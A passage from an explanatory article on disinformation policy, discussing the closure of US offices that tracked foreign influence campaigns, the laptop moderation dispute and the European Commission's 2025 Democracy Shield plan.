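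The complaint about censorship has some basis. Before the 2020 election, FBI officials warned platforms to expect a Russian hack-and-leak operation. When the *New York Post* published material from Hunter Biden's laptop that October, Twitter blocked links to the story and Facebook limited its spread, although the laptop was real. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a lawsuit over officials' contacts with platforms because the plaintiffs couldn't show that those contacts had harmed them. It didn't rule on whether the officials had violated the Constitution.

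Critics replied that the offices tracked foreign governments and had no power to remove anyone's posts. James Rubin, who had led the State Department office's predecessor, called the closure unilateral disarmament in an information war with Russia and China. Rules on what officials may say to platforms would have addressed the laptop problem more directly than closing the offices did. Officials could still have told the public that a video was Russian without asking a company to delete it.

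In late 2026, US intelligence agencies were still briefing Congress on Russia's campaign to influence the midterms, but they did so in secret and left most public warnings to others. The clearest loss is the quick public statement, like the one that followed the Bucks County video.

### Europe's Democracy Shield

By contrast, the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield in November 2025, a plan to protect elections and public debate. It includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where governments can share warnings and methods. It also includes a network of fact-checkers and a procedure under the Digital Services Act for responding to large incidents.

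Most of this should help Europeans detect campaigns and tell one another about them. Smaller countries without an agency like VIGINUM probably have the most to gain. But researchers and officials spotted Doppelganger on X and the Macron story early, so detection was not the main problem in either case. The plan gives the Commission no new power to make a platform act on their warnings. Participation in the centre is voluntary, and national governments, including Slovakia's, are still responsible for blocking RT's websites.
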